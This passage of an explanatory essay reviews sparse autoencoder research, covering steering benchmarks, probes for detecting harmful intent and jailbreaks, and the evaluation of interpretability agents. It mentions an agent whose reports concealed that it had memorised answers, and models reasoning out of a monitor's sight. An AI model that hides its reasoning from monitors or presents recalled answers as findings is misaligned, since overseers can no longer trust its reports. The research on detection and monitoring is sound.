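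With latents chosen this way, SAE steering on several of the forums did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored around 0.6, compared with the 0.14 to 0.19 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. Prompting also improved and still scored higher.

On the concept rating alone, though, the SAEs had nearly caught up with prompting, so the remaining gap must come mostly from the other two ratings, fluency and following the request. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and say this makes it less useful in production. They see more use for it in research, as a way to check whether a label is right.

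The results were particularly sensitive to the minimum of 50 posts per tag, but the measure of steering suitability made only a modest difference. When Jørgensen and Hansen left that measure out and matched latents to tags by correlation alone, the latents still steered the model towards the right topic. This counts in favour of SAEs, because a latent that fires on text about baseball need not cause a model to write about baseball. Durmus and colleagues had less success in 2024, when features for political views and social bias often had side effects that their labels did not predict. The difference may be that tags such as "alcohol" and "dinosaur" name topics, and it is much easier to push a model towards a topic than to change one of its attitudes and leave the rest alone.

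### How comparable the two set-ups are

The near tie with LoRA depends on comparing scores from two different experiments.

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Concepts | Published latent labels | Stack Exchange tags |
| Pairs of latent and concept tested | 500 concepts fixed in advance | The 50 best matches per forum |
| Steering strength | One for all latents | Tuned for each latent |
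| Change to the activation | Adds the latent's direction | Clamps the latent |

(The entry on AxBench's steering strength is Jørgensen and Hansen's description of it.)

The third row matters most. AxBench chooses the concepts first and then tests each method on them. In the rebuttal, a tag enters the test only if some latent matches it unusually well, so the SAE's latents in effect determine which concepts are tested. Jørgensen and Hansen have shown that a dictionary contains *some* latents that steer well, and that people can find them. But a user who needs a particular concept wants to know how likely the dictionary is to have a good latent for it.

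One of their checks suggests that the choice of latents matters. They compared the latents their procedure had selected with a random set, using the original published labels for both. The selected latents steered better, so the new labels can't account for all of the improvement.

Wu and colleagues' LoRA score also comes from the original 500 concepts, and nobody reran LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags, possibly because they are simpler to understand, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. The same goes for difference-in-means, which the SAEs now appear to beat easily. The obvious next experiment would be to rerun both methods on the tags. The tagged posts could supply the positive and negative examples needed for each tag.

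The tuning and the clamping probably matter less. dlouapre had found in the Eiffel Tower experiment that clamping works better than adding the direction, but when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their published labels, the scores largely agreed with those in AxBench. If those latents got the same clamping and tuning as the others, as seems likely, neither change does much for a badly chosen latent. The test also replicates AxBench, which is welcome because Jørgensen and Hansen set out to defend SAEs.

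The difference in sparsity between the two sets of SAEs doesn't seem to explain the result either. Wu and colleagues used SAEs with more active latents per token, and some later work suggested that sparser ones should steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen tried both kinds and saw little difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their procedure by hand while looking at concept ratings, which could have tailored it to their data. To guard against this, they left four forums and one of the two layers out of the tuning. A more serious limit, reported in an appendix, is that they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs from Llama Scope. dlouapre had also got poor results on this model.

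The judge made mistakes too. Asked to draw a house in text characters, a model steered with a latent for physical training built it largely out of the word "hypertrophy", and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A model steered with a latent for Spain also got 0 when it was asked for a block of code and wrote the comment in Spanish. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, each such mistake reduces it to 0. Such errors may hurt SAEs more than prompts, because a prompted model has the concept's name in its prompt and is likely to use it. Jørgensen and Hansen had a small group of students rate some answers. The students were somewhat more generous than the judge, but their ratings showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

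The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A latent picked by its automatic label usually steers badly, a minority of latents steer about as well as low-compute fine-tuning, and prompting works better than both.

### Could the benchmark have come sooner?

The prompting half of AxBench could not have been run in 2023, because the models in the first SAE papers, such as Pythia-70M, only continue text. Given an instruction to mention baseball, they would have continued it like any other passage. The comparison first made sense in May 2024, when Anthropic had an SAE for a commercial chat model, but only Anthropic could run it. Everyone else had to wait for Gemma Scope, and AxBench followed that quite quickly for a benchmark of its size.

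The detection half of AxBench could have come earlier, since teams in 2023 had everything it needed except the labelled text, which they could easily have made.

The labels for all 500 concepts in AxBench cost less than five dollars, and Potts says the group built the benchmark in a few months on a very small budget. He thinks Anthropic could afford to produce a new version every week. The organisations with the most resources could have paid for such a benchmark but did not want one, and some of their researchers had given reasons for this.

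### The argument for research without fixed metrics

Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that observation should play a much larger role in interpretability than it does in most of machine learning. Both worked on SAEs at Anthropic, which published the essay on 8 March 2024, about ten weeks before *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

Olah and Jermyn start from the premise that the field is immature. Researchers don't agree on its basic concepts, including whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features at all. In a mature science, a single number from an experiment may be enough to decide between two well-understood theories, but in a young one the right theory may not have occurred to anybody yet. Their example is a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy, who could not have considered nuclear physics. A single number gives someone in that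 position too little information to suggest a new idea.

They also think numbers can mislead. Some interpretability papers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to something of interest, and then measure it carefully. Olah and Jermyn regard this as a kind of cargo-cult science, because the weak point is whether the metric tracks the thing of interest, and error bars can't show that. In an example from their own team, Anthropic tried a new sparsity penalty for SAEs, based on the tanh function, and the summary statistics looked promising. The team realised that the statistics were misleading only when it later looked at the features themselves.

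They propose replacing metrics with what they call the signal of structure. An observation is trustworthy if it contains a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke, for example, didn't need a significance test when he saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century. Such a finding would hold up even if Hooke had cherry-picked it from many uninteresting specimens.

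Much of this has held up. Reconstruction error and automated labelling scores were the kind of metrics Olah and Jermyn warned about. Karvonen and colleagues complained in 2025 that most work on improving SAEs still relied on proxies whose practical relevance was unclear. AxBench also shows how a metric can mislead. A reader could conclude from the average of 0.165 that SAE latents are useless for steering, but a closer look at individual latents showed that some work well.

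The signal of structure can show that something exists, but not that one method does a job better than another. One striking latent is enough to prove that a model has a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Judging whether latents are a good way to steer requires knowing how often they fail, so dull latents count as much as striking ones, and cherry-picking becomes a problem. Anthropic's 2024 comparison used seven concepts for which steering with a feature had already worked, while AxBench used 500 without first checking whether steering worked on them.

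Olah and Jermyn's own rule also calls for one kind of baseline. They warn that some heat maps of image classifiers look richly structured only because the original image is, so researchers must consider every possible source of that structure. The structure an SAE finds could come from the text, which is why Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn, had used a shuffled model as a control in 2023.

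Olah and Jermyn say in the essay that quantitative work has its place and that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative results. They say nothing against comparing a method with a prompt. Still, a researcher who had absorbed the essay's main message would have felt little pressure to build a benchmark.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI showed a milder form of the same reluctance. They said their test on 61 labelled datasets took little compute but had a major limitation, which was that it made strong assumptions about which features are natural. That worry is reasonable if the aim is to learn what concepts a model uses, but it doesn't matter to a practitioner who just wants to detect spam.

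### Potts's answer

Potts has some sympathy with this position, and agrees that a benchmark can encourage researchers to keep making small improvements to old ideas. His objection is that a shared benchmark also gives an unknown group with an odd idea a way to get a hearing, because it can score well. Without one, he argues, a field follows fashion, and well-known groups get attention for whatever they do while everyone else has to justify every assumption.

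Potts draws on his background in linguistics. Noam Chomsky published *The Minimalist Program* in 1995 and has always presented it as a research programme rather than a theory. Potts says it is a running joke among linguists that, after more than 30 years of intense study, it is still only a programme. Researchers who consider their field too young for fixed standards may go on thinking so indefinitely.

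Potts admits to some sour grapes here, since Anthropic's ideas get attention automatically and his group's mostly get it when they do well on a benchmark. The rise of SAEs fits his account well, because the field adopted them before it had much evidence that they were useful. The aftermath of AxBench fits less well, because a benchmark result from outsiders doesn't seem to have been enough to get attention. Potts himself says that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until influential insiders began to say similar things, and that opinion then changed abruptly.

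### Publication venues and reviewers

Another possible reason for the missing baselines is that much of the work never went through peer review, where a reviewer can demand another baseline. Anthropic published both of its main SAE papers on its own website, Transformer Circuits Thread, which also carries the team's informal monthly updates.

The other main papers did go through review, however.

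| Work | Where it appeared | Simple methods it compared SAEs with |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Workshop at NeurIPS 2023, then ICLR 2024 | Other label-free decompositions |
| Bricken and colleagues | Anthropic's website, October 2023 | Neurons |
| Templeton and colleagues | Anthropic's website, May 2024 | Difference-in-means, on seven concepts |
| Marks and colleagues, on SHIFT | ICLR 2025 | Keyword-based classifier, neurons |
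| Gao and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | Single coordinates of the activation |
| Wu and colleagues | ICML 2025 | Prompting, probes, difference-in-means, bag of words |

NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are the three largest machine learning conferences. The workshop where Cunningham and colleagues first presented their work was about tracing a model's behaviour back to its causes. In 2025, ICLR chose both Gao and colleagues' paper and the one on SHIFT for talks, which it offers to a small fraction of the papers it accepts.

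There is little evidence of what the reviewers asked for. The published papers show only that a paper could be accepted without a comparison with a full probe or a prompt. Reviewers may have asked for one and accepted a reason for leaving it out. They may also have thought it irrelevant, as it arguably was to Cunningham and colleagues' claim that latents are easier to describe than the alternatives. It seems more relevant to the work of Gao and colleagues, who were already scoring their latents on labelled data.

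Open discussion on forums has left a clearer record. A reader asked about the ICA baseline in the comments on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the forum post that announced Cunningham and colleagues' paper. One of the researchers replied that ICA had received much less data than the SAEs because they had found no working version that ran on GPUs. The researcher doubted that more data would help much, because ICA can't find more directions than the activation has entries and so misses rare features. They added that it might still do better than the version in the paper, and that they would like to see someone try. The exchange was a good one, though the baseline was again label-free.

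In May 2024, Casper directly requested comparisons with practical alternatives in *EIS XIII*, a forum post on *Scaling Monosemanticity*. He objected that the paper did not yet show SAEs to be "helpful and competitive" for diagnosing and debugging models, and he accused Anthropic of overselling the work in the name of safety. Casper had no power to delay publication until someone ran the comparison, and as an outsider he could not run it on Claude himself.

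Where a paper was published therefore explains less than one might expect about whether it included the comparison. Conference papers lacked it about as often as papers on Anthropic's website, and Anthropic's team included a small one though no conference required it. Peer review can enforce a standard that a field already has, but before 2025 interpretability researchers had not agreed that a method for steering or detection should be compared with a prompt or a probe.

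## Google DeepMind's test of its own method

SAEs had done badly in comparisons before AxBench. Two small studies from autumn 2024 found them mostly no better than existing tools, though a third, in December, found them better. None of the three changed the field's direction much. In March 2025 the team that had built Gemma Scope published a negative result of its own. Critics of SAEs soon cited it as a verdict on the whole approach, though the main experiment covered only one task on one model.

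### Three comparisons from 2024

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether SAE latents encode a city's country separately from its continent. They swapped parts of one activation for parts of another. If certain latents encode Toronto's country, giving them the values they take for Tokyo should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. The researchers kept 40 cities for which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, could recall both facts. From these they built 3,200 swaps, half aimed at the country and half at the continent, and trained a mask to choose which latents to swap.

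They compared four public SAEs with the activation's individual entries, which they call neurons, and with distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns its own directions from the swaps. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target fact and one for preserving the other. For swaps aimed at the country, the scores were:

| What the researchers swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
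|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| Latents, OpenAI's SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Latents, Joseph Bloom's SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Latents, two SAEs from Apollo Research | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

Three of the SAEs did worse than neurons and OpenAI's did about as well, but neurons were a weak baseline. In layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country, and the continent stayed the same only 46% of the time. An edit that changed nothing would score at least 50, because the continent would always stay the same. Bloom's SAE scored below 50 in layer 1, where replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, without any swap, made the model lose about half its knowledge of the cities.

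The DAS result shows that the activations contain separate directions for the two facts, which an SAE could in principle have found. DAS's lead is probably somewhat inflated, though. The researchers split the swaps, not the cities, into training and test sets, so the test cities also appeared in training. Geiger had also led the work on DAS and so had a stake in the comparison.

A month later, in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology relevant to weapons. From a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, they kept only those that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, to make sure it knew the answer. This left 172 questions for the first-generation Gemma 2B.

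The method clamps biology latents to a negative value whenever they fire. Setting a latent to zero had no noticeable effect. Clamping one latent for natural selection and adaptation to about −20 made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one, with more than 99% confidence, on a question about bacteria in bats. Clamping randomly chosen latents either had no effect or caused large side effects.

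The baseline was RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's activations on text it should forget and preserves them on other text. On Gemma 2 2B, RMU and clamping could remove about the same amount of knowledge. Clamping did more harm to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, but seemed to do less harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. The researchers concluded that SAEs would have to improve to match fine-tuning, which seems fair despite the mixed results on side effects.

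The researchers also ran a good random control. They still used the biology latents as detectors, but when one fired, they pushed the activation along a random latent's direction instead. This removed much less knowledge from Gemma 2 2B. On the older model it worked just as well as the original method, so there the SAE may have served only to detect when to disrupt the activation, which a linear probe can also do. They did not test a steering vector made from biology and non-biology prompts, but listed it as future work.

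The questions were also flawed. The older model got 39 of its 172 questions right under every ordering of the answer options, even when it could not see the question. The longest option was correct in 42% of the full set, so some of what the model appeared to forget may have been a test-taking trick. Work on the idea continued, and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports success with a version of clamping.

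The favourable result came from Tilde Research's *Sieve*, a December 2024 collaboration with Adam Karvonen. The company Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to find bugs. The tests were more reliable without regular expressions, but the model kept using them despite instructions not to, and a more insistent prompt made it fail to follow other instructions. *Sieve* used SAE latents to suppress the regular expressions. It compared steering with latents, either all the time or only when the relevant latent fired, against steering vectors and linear probes built from labelled examples, with 200 generations per method. It reported that the SAE methods gave the best trade-offs between control and side effects.

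This success also took little compute. According to the model page for Tilde Research's *sieve coding*, the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B took about nine hours on an A100, a common data-centre chip. Evaluating one steering method took about eight hours on one GPU.

But the comparison lacked a baseline that doesn't use activations. Ordinary software can detect a regular expression, so Benchify could discard any test that contains one and ask the model for another. When forum readers suggested this, one of the researchers replied that the team had not considered it and expected it to do well. If 10% of outputs break a rule, the model needs on average 1/0.9, or about 1.1, attempts per usable output. With 20 such independent rules, it needs 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8.2, so steering might still be worthwhile when there are many rules. Benchify had not put the SAE system into production at the time of the discussion.

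### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues wanted a task with an objective score that mattered to people outside interpretability and gave SAEs a good chance. They chose to detect whether a user is asking the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for help with something harmful. A prompt counts as harmful even if a jailbreak succeeds and the model complies. The out-of-distribution set differed from the training data in both its sources and its disguises:

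| | Training | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | Three other datasets, including harmless prompts that models often refuse |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and a string found by automated search | Two others |
| Rewrites that make a prompt harmless | Count the words in it; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; give synonyms for its key words |

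The rewrites are a useful precaution against a classifier that only detects alarming words. Such a classifier will wrongly flag a request to repeat a sinister sentence in capitals.

The team had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. A linear probe on layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the first two sets and about 0.999 on the third, where it ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about one of every thousand pairs. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Somewhere between five and 20 latents were enough to fit it, and these groups of latents also did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. On out-of-distribution prompts, they lost more accuracy than the linear probe.

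Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary documents formatted as user messages, not on the model's own conversations, so they might have missed concepts that matter in chat. The researchers therefore fine-tuned them on real chat data, which closed about half the gap between them and the better-performing linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

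The DeepMind team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This probe could use everything the SAE had preserved, not just a few latents. On familiar prompts it performed almost as well as a probe on the original activation, but out of distribution its AUROC was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned SAE. With the fine-tuned SAE, it would misrank about one in 25 pairs of positive and negative prompts. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that the linear probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

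Because the linear probe baseline scored 0.999, the experiment could show that SAEs were as good as a probe but had almost no room to show that they were better. The researchers say they would have been encouraged if SAEs, a clearly different method, had come close. They were also surprised by how well the probe did, and suggest that developers could use linear probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

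SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This presumably helped the linear probe too, since it might otherwise have learned the same false cues. Kantamneni and colleagues had shown on other datasets that an ordinary probe can also expose such cues, but the DeepMind researchers doubted that they would have noticed this one with linear probes alone.

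### Why the team expected the opposite

The team expected SAE probes to beat supervised probes on unfamiliar prompts, but not on familiar ones, where supervised probes have the advantage. A classifier can learn three things from its training data: accidental patterns in the particular examples, misleading cues that hold throughout the training distribution but not elsewhere, and the real signal. With enough data, the accidental patterns cancel out, so performance on unfamiliar prompts depends on whether the classifier relies more on the real signal than on the misleading cues.

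The researchers assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they therefore hoped that a probe limited to a few latents would be harder to mislead than an ordinary one.

After the experiment, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat the linear probe. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few of the model's concepts, perhaps because it depends on the labellers' judgement, though that would not easily explain why the linear probe worked so well on new datasets. The SAEs may also have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. Or the misleading cues may have clean latents of their own, in which case limiting the probe to a few latents would not exclude them. The question-mark latent,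 for example, was among the best single latents until the team cleaned the data.

A commenter on the report, like one on Kantamneni and colleagues' post, pointed out that the labels may not match how the model represents the concept. The commenter proposed using SAEs to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. This test seems fairer to SAEs. If their latents capture the concepts the model uses, they should do well on it.

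### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, a coauthor of the report, defended it in an exchange on X, which Marks copied to the forum where the report had appeared. Nanda said people had hoped that SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. He still found the first hope promising and said the team had tested the other two.

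Marks disagreed, arguing that the experiment tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, a probe on a few latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. Marks would accept a test in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use, as in SHIFT.

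This is a strong objection to the experiments with a few latents, and it fits the team's own second thoughts. It doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction, which wasn't limited to a few latents. If an SAE broke activations down completely, its reconstruction would contain everything in the original, and the probe would lose nothing. The loss of 0.04 to 0.05 is therefore direct evidence against completeness, at least for these SAEs, but we can infer little from it about whether the latents are crisp.

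Nanda replied that the judgement also rested on other evidence. Several attempts at useful tasks had failed, the list of known SAE flaws was growing, and the few successes seemed niche, contrived or exploratory. The team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent result. Nanda gave it some weight because detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. Nanda would have been happy with an SAE slightly worse than the probe, but thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

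The report also describes a flaw in how researchers score automated labels. They usually average the score over all latents, regardless of how often each one fires. A hypothetical SAE might have 131,072 latents, of which 3,584 are uninterpretable, fire constantly and do all the reconstruction, while each of the others detects one particular pair of words. About 97% of the latents would be easy to describe, so the average score would be high, but nearly all the latents active on any given token would be uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires.

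Later, someone replying to Marks compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at data but often divide it in unhelpful places. Marks mostly agreed and had already been treating SAEs that way, but conceded that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate account of a model, and that these people probably did need to change their minds a lot.

### Why this result changed opinion

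Potts puts the sudden change of opinion down to the influence of insiders, and calls it irrational.

Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Early in 2025, a reader of the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* expected the bad news about random models to be overblown, and pointed out that half of mechanistic interpretability was SAEs. The reader was treating the method's popularity as evidence that it works. After the DeepMind report, the forum post *SAE vs. RepE* quoted a critique of SAEs by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. There, Hendrycks mentions that DeepMind had "recently deprioritized" the field before mentioning that SAEs had lost to a simple baseline.

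A commenter on the DeepMind report described an even earlier result that few people had noticed, published only as one figure in a longer paper. In 2023, the commenter's group found that difference-in-means worked well for both classification and steering, while linear probes classified well but were useless for steering. AxBench later found much the same pattern. The group left SAEs out of its comparison because they were so new, although Cunningham was working on them in the same training programme at the time.

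The simpler explanation is that the evidence had accumulated. AxBench, the study of 113 datasets and the DeepMind report came out within two months. Smith and colleagues cite the first two, along with Farrell and colleagues' work on unlearning, and mention that Apollo Research had just found that linear probes detect deception better than SAEs do. They call their own probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". If outside results helped change the insiders' minds, those results mattered more than Potts allows.

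Insiders and outsiders were also less distinct than his account suggests. Nanda was the senior author of the study of 113 datasets. Arthur Conmy, who worked on unlearning with Farrell, was a coauthor of both Gemma Scope and the DeepMind report. So Conmy, an insider, had already coauthored an unfavourable comparison in October 2024, and it made little difference.

It is also reasonable to give more weight to a negative result from people who built the method. An outside team might fail because it used SAEs badly, which is less likely for the team that trained Gemma Scope. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that SAEs fail on a given task 90% of the time if they are not useful. If they are useful, they still fail 50% of the time for outsiders but only 20% of the time for experts. An outsider's failure then multiplies the odds that SAEs are not useful by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and an expert's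 failure multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Starting from even odds, the probability that SAEs are not useful rises to 64% after an outsider's failure and 82% after an expert's.

With the same numbers, three independent failures by outsiders multiply the odds by 1.8³, or about 5.8, which is more than a single failure by experts does. A reader who ignored several outside results and was then persuaded by one from Google DeepMind was therefore not weighing the evidence well, even allowing for expertise. Results on 500 concepts or 113 datasets should also be stronger evidence about steering or classification in general than a result from one task on one model.

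Along with its results, the DeepMind report announced that the team was giving SAE research a lower priority and turning to comparing models with one another, interpreting models trained to deceive, and studying models that reason at length. Readers can learn from such a decision because it reflects failed attempts and private doubts that never become papers. It is also much easier to pass on than a table of AUROC scores. The forum's moderators featured the report and praised it for conveying a deeper shift in response to negative results and for seeming well calibrated about the size of that shift.

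The accumulated evidence probably explains most of why the team changed its mind, and the team's standing explains why others followed so quickly. The evidence for the second claim is limited to Potts's observations and a few forum posts, because nobody surveyed researchers before and after. Not everyone followed. In its work for Rakuten, Goodfire objected that recent evaluations, including DeepMind's, had mostly used clean labels and test data much like the training data. The first objection is fair, but the second doesn't fit the DeepMind experiment, whose main test used new datasets and new jailbreaks. Around the same time as the report, Anthropic published work based on transcoders, close relatives of SAEs. Conmy called it exciting but still thought SAEs had achieved too little for what the field had invested in them.

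## Checking interpretability findings produced by AI

In almost all the cases so far, people chose which comparisons to run, but AI systems now do part of that work. In automated labelling, a language model only describes what a latent responds to, and people decide what to do with the description. An interpretability agent forms hypotheses about a model's internals, designs experiments to test them and reports a conclusion. Some AI systems run a whole research project, including choosing the method and writing the paper.

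### When a label is wrong

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised Italian topics in one of their datasets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989. GPT-4o, which wrote the descriptions, labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone relying on the labels would miss this latent when searching for Italy and find it by mistake when searching for scientists.

Another latent picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.782, but its label was about strings of numbers and mathematical notation. The label may be right and the score misleading, because the latent could be responding to an accidental feature of the headlines. It's impossible to tell from the label and score alone which is wrong, so someone has to read the text that activates the latent, preferably text from outside the dataset.

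Researchers score labels by how well they predict a latent's activity on other passages. Smith and colleagues used passages from the whole range of activity, plus some on which the latent doesn't fire. But a wrong label can pass if few of the passages distinguish it from the right one. For example, the label "scientific authors" would predict the activity of a latent that fires on Italian quite well if most of the Italian passages in the test happened to be lists of authors with Italian surnames.

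Averaging the scores over a dictionary can hide a worse problem, as in Smith and colleagues' hypothetical SAE, where 3,584 unreadable latents do all the reconstruction and the other 127,488 each detect one pair of words. Let $s_i$ be the label score of latent $i$ and $f_i$ the share of tokens on which it fires. The usual average over $M$ latents and the frequency-weighted one are

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

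If each word-pair latent scores 1 and each unreadable latent scores 0, the unweighted average is 127,488 / 131,072, or about 0.97. The weighted average multiplies each score by how often the latent fires, then divides by the sum of the frequencies. The 3,584 unreadable latents fire on every token, so their frequencies add up to 3,584. Each token can complete only one word pair, so the frequencies of the word-pair latents add up to at most 1. The weighted average is therefore at most 1 / 3,585, or about 0.0003.

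No real SAE is this bad, but the choice of average affected Smith and colleagues' own results. In their JumpReLU SAEs, latents that fired more often tended to have lower label scores. They tried a version with an extra penalty on these frequent latents. Under the usual average, the JumpReLU designs scored slightly below Gated and TopK, with no clear pattern. Under a weighted average, the version with the penalty tended to beat the standard JumpReLU.

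Weighting can also hide rare but important latents. A latent for deception might fire on one token in a million, so it would barely affect the weighted average even if it were the one a safety researcher most needed to understand. It makes sense to report both the weighted and unweighted averages, as Smith and colleagues did.

Even a correct label may describe an artifact of the SAE rather than something in the model. People who want to explain a model often start with its most important latents, those whose removal most harms its predictions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random seeds. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in one SAE had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. GPT-2's activations vary mostly along a single direction, and each SAE represents that direction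 with a different set of latents. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, where this direction is less dominant, about nine in ten of the top latents had a match. A labelling system would describe the latents with equal confidence in both cases, so noticing the problem requires training a second SAE.

### Agents that run their own experiments

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built to explain circuits. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task, such as finishing the sentence about Alice and Bob. Most are attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, could check which tokens a head attends to and which words the head's output favours, and could replace that output with the head's output from another prompt. In each round it proposed three to five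 hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It needed an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

To validate the agent, the researchers took six published human circuit analyses and had GPT-5 match the agent's explanations to the human ones. They also included a simple baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and explained each component in a single pass. The agent agreed with the human explanations fairly often, but the baseline did about as well overall.

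Haklay and colleagues point out that this test doesn't score the agent's investigation, even though the agent often designed sensible new prompts to check whether a hypothesis held more widely. That is true, but good experiments should lead to better explanations at least some of the time, and if they do, this test could not detect it.

Agreement with published work is weak evidence because Claude was trained on some of it. When the researchers asked about the Alice and Bob circuit without providing any experimental results, Claude listed the heads by layer and number and gave their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Readers of Claude's reports would have had no reason to suspect this, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and still got some components wrong. Claude could also guess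 a plausible mechanism, without any experiments, for another circuit that tracks which box each object is in.

The human answers were not fully reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that described this head correctly might lose points for disagreeing with the earlier description.

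To find out whether Claude was using the evidence at all, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy changed little until $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7 and then fell sharply, so memory can't explain everything. Below 0.7, Claude may have been relying on memory, or it may have seen the pattern through the noise. This is a useful random control for any agent, because an agent that reaches the same conclusions from completely shuffled data did not get them from the data.

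The researchers also devised a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score, from −1 to 1, how well a grouping puts similar heads together. The system scores in the table are averages over 15 groupings for each task.

| Task | Random groups | Human groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
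| Alice and Bob, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Alice and Bob, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task but mostly trailed the human researchers. Scores varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, well above the human one. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose among runs, which is sensible, but the winning score then overstates how well the system usually does. The test also covers only the groupings, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly.

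The agents in AuditBench and in the study by Cywiński and colleagues faced a better test. Researchers had planted the secrets themselves, so they knew the right answer, and the agents could not have learned it from a published paper. But a planted secret may leave clearer traces than a natural one, as Cywiński and colleagues found with their first set of models.

### Turning activations into text

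Some newer tools, such as the activation oracles in AuditBench, translate a model's activations directly into sentences without using a dictionary of latents. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks to present-day safety work. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

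The need for interpretability findings is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only what the model writes may miss more.

These translations are harder to check than labels, which make claims about many passages and can be tested on new ones. A translation describes a single activation, and there is usually no record of the correct answer to compare it with. Researchers could test whether the translation predicts what the model does next. They would also need a baseline, a language model that tries to predict the same behavior from the conversation alone, without the activations. If the baseline does equally well, the translation may be only a good guess from context.

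### AI systems as researchers

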